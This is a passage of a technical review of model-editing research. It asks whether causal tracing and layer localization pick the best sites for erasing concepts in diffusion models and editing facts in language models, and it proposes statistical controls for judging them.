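| 4 | 91.5 | 68.4 | 87.6 | 83.8 | 94.2 |
| 5 | 93.0 | 70.8 | 89.2 | 83.2 | 92.7 |
| 6 | 93.0 | 69.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 | 90.0 |
| 7 | 94.0 | 71.7 | 87.0 | 97.0 | 94.0 |
| 8 | 94.0 | 80.7 | 80.3 | 94.1 | 90.6 |
| 9 | 94.5 | 77.1 | 86.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| 10 | 99.0 | 80.1 | 83.2 | 90.6 | 96.2 |

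Efficacy on RoAD was 100% at every layer except layer 10, where it was 99.6%. On TIMED, layers 1 and 7 both reach about 72% generality, but layer 7 has fewer side effects, with specificity six points higher. Layers 0 and 4 are nearly identical on both measures. With only eight entries in the TIMED list, the standard error of a specificity near 85% could be as large as 13 points. Comparing layers on the same entries reduces the error, but the six-point gap could still be due to chance.

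Both results can be true because the two methods choose the new output differently. Each layer of the encoder adds its output to a running sum. For one token, and leaving out normalization,

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l,$$

where $h_l$ is the sum before layer $l$, $a_l$ is the output of self-attention and $m_l$ is the output of the MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Diff-QuickFix replaces the $a_l$ for "Van Gogh" with the $a_l$ that the same layer would produce for "painting". At layer 0, this happens before any layer has added anything, so all later layers build on the altered sum. At layer 5, $h_5$ already contains what five layers added in response to "Van Gogh", and the edit leaves that in place.

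ReFACT edits $m_l$ and accepts any vector that moves the encoder's final output towards the target, such as "Joe Biden", even if the layer would not normally produce that vector. Such a vector can cancel what earlier layers have added, which is probably why the choice of layer matters so little. The last layer is an exception. ReFACT changes the last token of the subject but measures the result at the end-of-text token, and no attention layer follows the MLP in layer 11 to carry the change between them. This is presumably why the table stops at layer 10.

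Two experiments would test this explanation. One would apply ReFACT's search to the attention outputs of layers 1 to 11, and the other would apply Diff-QuickFix's local target to the MLPs. If the first succeeded and the second failed, the choice of target would explain the disagreement, not the choice between attention and MLP.

Some evidence suggests that the target matters even when the site stays the same. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) describes attempts to erase nudity at the site that Basu and colleagues had located. Diff-QuickFix reduced the nudity score on a set of unsafe prompts from 24.81% to 7.09%, but the CLIP score on everyday captions fell from 0.310 to 0.273. A stronger variant, which pushed the first block's output towards random vectors, reduced the nudity score to 0.75% and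 the CLIP score to 0.187. The paper's own method, HiRM, also trains only the first block, but sets the target for the last block's output. Lee and colleagues report that HiRM removes concepts with little effect on others. Training each of the other blocks with the same target would show whether the first is a better place to edit.

To find out why ReFACT outperformed TIME on RoAD, Arad and colleagues changed TIME to edit only the end-of-text token, which made it more like ReFACT. In one version they also aimed the edit directly at the new person's name. Generality on the tuning list fell from 42% to between 17% and 31%. They attributed the difference between the methods to the component edited, which is cross-attention in TIME and the text encoder's MLPs in ReFACT. But none of these versions of TIME searched for its new output as ReFACT does, so the comparison still changes both the site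 and the method.

### Whether tracing predicts the best layer

Hase and colleagues tested the link between localization and editing in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They used 652 facts that the model already knew, such as the country a city is in. For each fact, they ran causal tracing, the noise-and-restore method that Basu and colleagues later adapted to images, and measured how much of the right answer's probability each layer brought back. They then rewrote each fact with ROME, which edits the MLP of a single layer, and repeated this at nine different layers. With $p$ for the probability of the new answer before the edit and $p'$ for the probability after it, the score was

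$$\frac{p'-p}{1-p},$$

the share of the possible increase that the edit achieved.

The correlation between the tracing effect and the score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual site, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The first comparison left little variation for tracing to explain. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably came from failures at the last layer. The evidence is stronger across the full set of experiments, which covered four editing methods and five tasks, including erasing a fact. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points, even though much of the variance remained unexplained. Tracing's contribution was clearest in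 an artificial task that used the same noisy input as tracing.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some of them happen to do so. An edit to one layer may then override what the others contribute. They still see some use in tracing because it also pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

Some results for image models fit this account. The 2023 search found that most cross-attention layers in the UNet were not important for restoring a concept, yet TIME, UCE and LocoEdit all edit cross-attention with some success. In DeepFloyd, Basu and colleagues found that the layers controlling Van Gogh's style start at layer 12 and those controlling Monet's start at layer 16, but closed-form edits there failed. They attribute the failure to the T5 text encoder, in which tokens after the artist's name also carry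 style information, but the edit changes only the name's last token.

Recent erasure methods also use very different sites. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* describes two that prune individual weights in feed-forward layers, one that switches off neurons in cross-attention, and one that ranks modules of the text encoder. *Concept Acupuncturist* fine-tunes a single cross-attention block. If edits at all these sites work, a concept can be erased at many sites, and success at one of them is weak evidence of where the model stores it. Similarly, Arad and colleagues found that edits to facial expressions worked better in the text encoder's lower layers. They took this as a sign that those layers encode emotions, but it may only reflect where their edit has the most effect.

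Basu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the edit worked only at layer 0, the layer that tracing had picked. But this shows only that tracing and editing agree on average. Hase and colleagues asked whether an edit to a particular fact works better where tracing finds that fact, and the answer can be no even when the averages agree. An equivalent test for images would measure, for each of many styles, how much a layer matters in tracing and how well an edit works there.

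The relationship between tracing scores and editing success also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two language models that write by filling in masked words over several steps. In LLaDA, average tracing scores and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked in layers well past those with high tracing scores. The study therefore chose its editing site by trying edits at different layers and token positions. Hase and colleagues' result doesn't rule out a close link in image models, but it shows that researchers have to measure the link in each model.

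### Located layers and the rest of the UNet

The evidence that LocoEdit works better than editing every cross-attention layer consists of example images. For some objects and facts, updating all the layers gave the wrong result, while updating only the located ones gave the right result. The examples don't show how often this happened, and they don't include styles. LocoEdit used the same $\lambda$ of 0.01 for all models. If Basu and colleagues kept that value for the comparison, editing 16 layers changed the model far more in total than editing two, and a weaker edit to all the layers might have done better. TIME edits all 16 layers and reached 83% efficacy on TIMED in Arad and colleagues' test.

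Basu and colleagues do give numbers for a comparison between LocoEdit in the UNet and Diff-QuickFix in the text encoder. They generated images of 80 objects in four locations and measured the CLIP score with the prompt, which was 30.04 before editing:

| Method | After removing a style | After removing an object |
|---|---|---|
| Diff-QuickFix, text encoder | 29.61 | 29.32 |
| LocoEdit, located UNet layers | 29.99 | 29.40 |

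The two methods removed styles about equally well, so LocoEdit's smaller loss after style edits is some evidence that its site is the better one to edit. For objects, LocoEdit changed the target less, which could by itself explain the difference of 0.08. Both comparisons use average scores for everyday scenes, which can hide serious damage to a few neighbouring concepts.

Basu and colleagues narrowed the site further by switching off neurons. They compared how strongly each of the 1,280 neurons in a located layer's keys or values activated for prompts with and without an artist's name. They then ranked the neurons by z-score (the difference relative to its spread) and switched off the top 30, 50 or 100. Switching off more neurons removed more of the style but lowered image quality further. They attribute the loss of quality to the neurons also carrying information about other attributes.

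Randomly chosen neurons might show the same pattern, because switching off more of a layer disrupts it more. Basu and colleagues did not test random sets of 30, 50 and 100 neurons, so we cannot tell from their scores how much the ranking contributed. They also computed the z-scores from a set of prompts that included the test prompts, so the effect may be smaller on new prompts.

### Tuning a few transformer blocks

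Zarei and colleagues compared localized and full fine-tuning in PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer with 28 blocks. They erased the styles of 30 artists, one at a time, by training the model to treat the artist's name as "a painting". They trained either all the blocks or only five, chosen with their attention-based ranking. After 200 training steps, both versions erased the target style about equally well, but the localized version better preserved other styles and had a better FID. It also trained 15–20% faster and used about 30% less memory.

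Erasure was similar in both versions, so this comes close to comparing side effects at matched efficacy. It shows that tuning five well-chosen blocks can be better than tuning all 28, but not that these five are better than another five. Tuning any five blocks would save about the same memory, and leaving the other 23 unchanged may be enough to protect other styles. Tuning five random blocks for the same number of steps would separate the effect of which blocks are tuned from the effect of how many.

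The comparison with a brute-force search supports the ranking more directly. The search tested all 28 runs of six adjacent blocks, including those that wrap around from the last block to the first. Withholding the artist's name from the ranking's six blocks lowered the CLIP score by 0.0194, which is 84% of the 0.0232 drop from the best run. Another set of blocks could produce a larger drop than the best run, because there are 376,740 ways to choose six blocks from 28.

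The search required measuring all 28 runs, but they published only the best result. The average over all the runs could serve as a control. If a typical run lowered the score by 0.018, the ranking would be little better than an arbitrary choice, while a typical drop of 0.005 would mean the ranking was good. Even then, the result would apply only to withholding a name from blocks, and the best blocks for that may not be the best to train. For example, removing Van Gogh's style by withholding his name took about 12 blocks, but tuning five blocks matched full tuning on average over the 30 artists. Perhaps trained blocks can also counteract what the other blocks add, much as Hase and colleagues suggest for language models.

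Jiang and colleagues located concepts more finely in autoregressive models, by layer, image scale and position in the image. They then erased nudity in two ways at the top 5% of these positions, either swapping in a neutral prompt while the model runs or fine-tuning with updates from those positions only. The closest comparison is S-VARE, which trains the full model with a similar objective. The results for 4,703 prompts, with FID and CLIP score on everyday captions, were:

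| Model | Edit | Nudity detections | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity-8B | None | 211 | 29.32 | 31.40 |
| Infinity-8B | S-VARE | 82 | 30.14 | 30.98 |
| Infinity-8B | Prompt swap at located positions | 55 | 52.42 | 28.03 |
| Infinity-8B | Fine-tuning at located positions | 75 | 29.90 | 31.12 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | None | 652 | 26.35 | 31.45 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | S-VARE | 151 | 27.83 | 30.50 |
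| HunyuanImage-3.0 | Prompt swap at located positions | 80 | 48.32 | 27.96 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | Fine-tuning at located positions | 112 | 26.88 | 31.15 |

Localized tuning removed more nudity than S-VARE and did less damage in both models, so a weaker edit can't explain its advantage here. The advantage could still come from editing only a small number of positions. The prompt swap used the same located positions and raised FID by more than 20 points, so a well-chosen site doesn't by itself prevent side effects.

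Adapting a method to a new model can also mean losing its localization step. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* adapts LocoEdit to SD3.5 and FLUX. LocoEdit's search assumes every layer receives the same text embedding, but these models update that embedding from block to block. The researchers instead set the keys and values to zero in three consecutive layers at a time and measured the CLIP score for 100 random MS-COCO captions. The score dropped most for layers 18 to 20 in SD3.5 and layers 1 to 3 in FLUX, so they edited those layers.

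These layers matter most for prompts in general, and editing them may be especially likely to affect other concepts. Poor results for this version of LocoEdit would therefore not be evidence against editing the layers that control a particular concept.

### Selecting and judging a site with the same score

LocoGen selects the layers for a style or object by the lowest CLIP score with the original text, and Basu and colleagues then judge LocoEdit by how much it lowers the CLIP score with the same concept. If changing the text input to a pair of layers distorted the image and so lowered the score, LocoGen would be more likely to select that pair. LocoEdit would then distort images in the same way, and the lower score would count as success.

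The two measurements are also more alike than they appear. LocoEdit changes the located layers so that they process "Van Gogh" much as they would process "painting", and the search had already swapped in almost the same text at those layers. A lower CLIP score after the edit therefore mainly confirms that the edit imitates the swap, and provides little new evidence that these layers are the best place to edit.

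The circularity does less harm for facts, because LocoGen selects the layers whose edited images score highest against the corrected text, and a ruined image would not get the highest score. The 2023 search had a similar protection, because it selected layers that raised the score by restoring a concept, while a successful edit had to lower the score. The same kind of distortion therefore could not help a layer in both tests.

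Choosing the site with the lowest measured score can also make it look better than it is, because scores vary by chance. If all 15 adjacent pairs of layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 had the same true score, and the measured averages varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.002, the lowest of the 15 would on average be about 0.0035 below the true score. Part of the brute-force search's 0.0038 lead in PixArt-α may be due to this effect.

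New prompts and seeds for the final test remove this advantage, but not a bias that CLIP shows on every image. Removing that bias requires a different kind of evaluator, such as people or a question-answering model that also checks the rest of the picture. Zarei and colleagues avoid part of the problem by ranking blocks by attention and using CLIP only to evaluate the edits.

### Designing a fair control

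A fair control edits random sites that are the same size as the located one and contain the same kind of weights. Sites with the same number of layers can differ in size. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the key and value matrices of the six middle cross-attention layers are four times as large as those of the outermost ones. LocoGen's sites for styles, objects and facts all lie among these six. Their size may be one reason for their influence, and a comparison with the outer layers could not rule this out.

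The edits should also have equal strength, which the same $\lambda$ doesn't guarantee. For a single source token $c$ and a requested change $r$, the size of the change in the weights is

$$\lVert W'-W\rVert = \frac{\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}{\lambda+\lVert c\rVert^2}.$$

All cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion receive the same $c$, but $r$ depends on each layer's matrix. In the text encoder, both $c$ and $r$ differ between layers. An evaluator can adjust $\lambda$ at each site until the total weight change is the same across sites, then compare how well the edits work. For fine-tuning, the evaluator can train every site on the same data and stop at the same total weight change.

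Side effects should be compared separately, at matched efficacy. If the located site has a generality of 80% and a specificity of 85%, while a random site has 60% and 90%, neither is clearly better. The evaluator should run each site at several strengths, plot specificity against generality, and compare specificity at a generality chosen in advance, such as 70%. Any random sites that never reach that generality should count as worse than the located site, because leaving them out would make random sites look better than they are. The study should also report how many there were.

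Let $S_L$ be the located site's specificity at the chosen level and $S_1,\dots,S_R$ the specificities of $R$ random sites. If the located site were no better than a random one, the probability of a rank at least this high would be

$$p = \frac{1+\#\{i : S_i \ge S_L\}}{R+1}.$$

The number of available sites limits a test that ranks the located site against others. The six large layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5 form only five adjacent pairs, so the located pair has a one in five probability of ranking first by chance. Including non-adjacent pairs gives 15 pairs and lowers that probability to one in 15. In PixArt-α, there are 98,280 ways to choose five of the 28 blocks, and comparing the located blocks with 20 random choices would be enough to bring the probability below 5%.

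The study should repeat the comparison for many concepts, because the best site for any one concept may be a matter of luck. It should then resample whole concepts to get a confidence interval for the located site's advantage. It should also test neighbouring concepts and combined scenes at the matched level of generality, since edits at two sites with the same generality may damage different things.

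Testing 50 edits at 15 sites and five strengths, with the 11 prompts and 24 seeds of the TIMED protocol, would require 990,000 images. Using four seeds instead of 24 would reduce this to 165,000, about six times as many as in the original test of TIME. Cutting seeds reduces precision less than cutting edits does.
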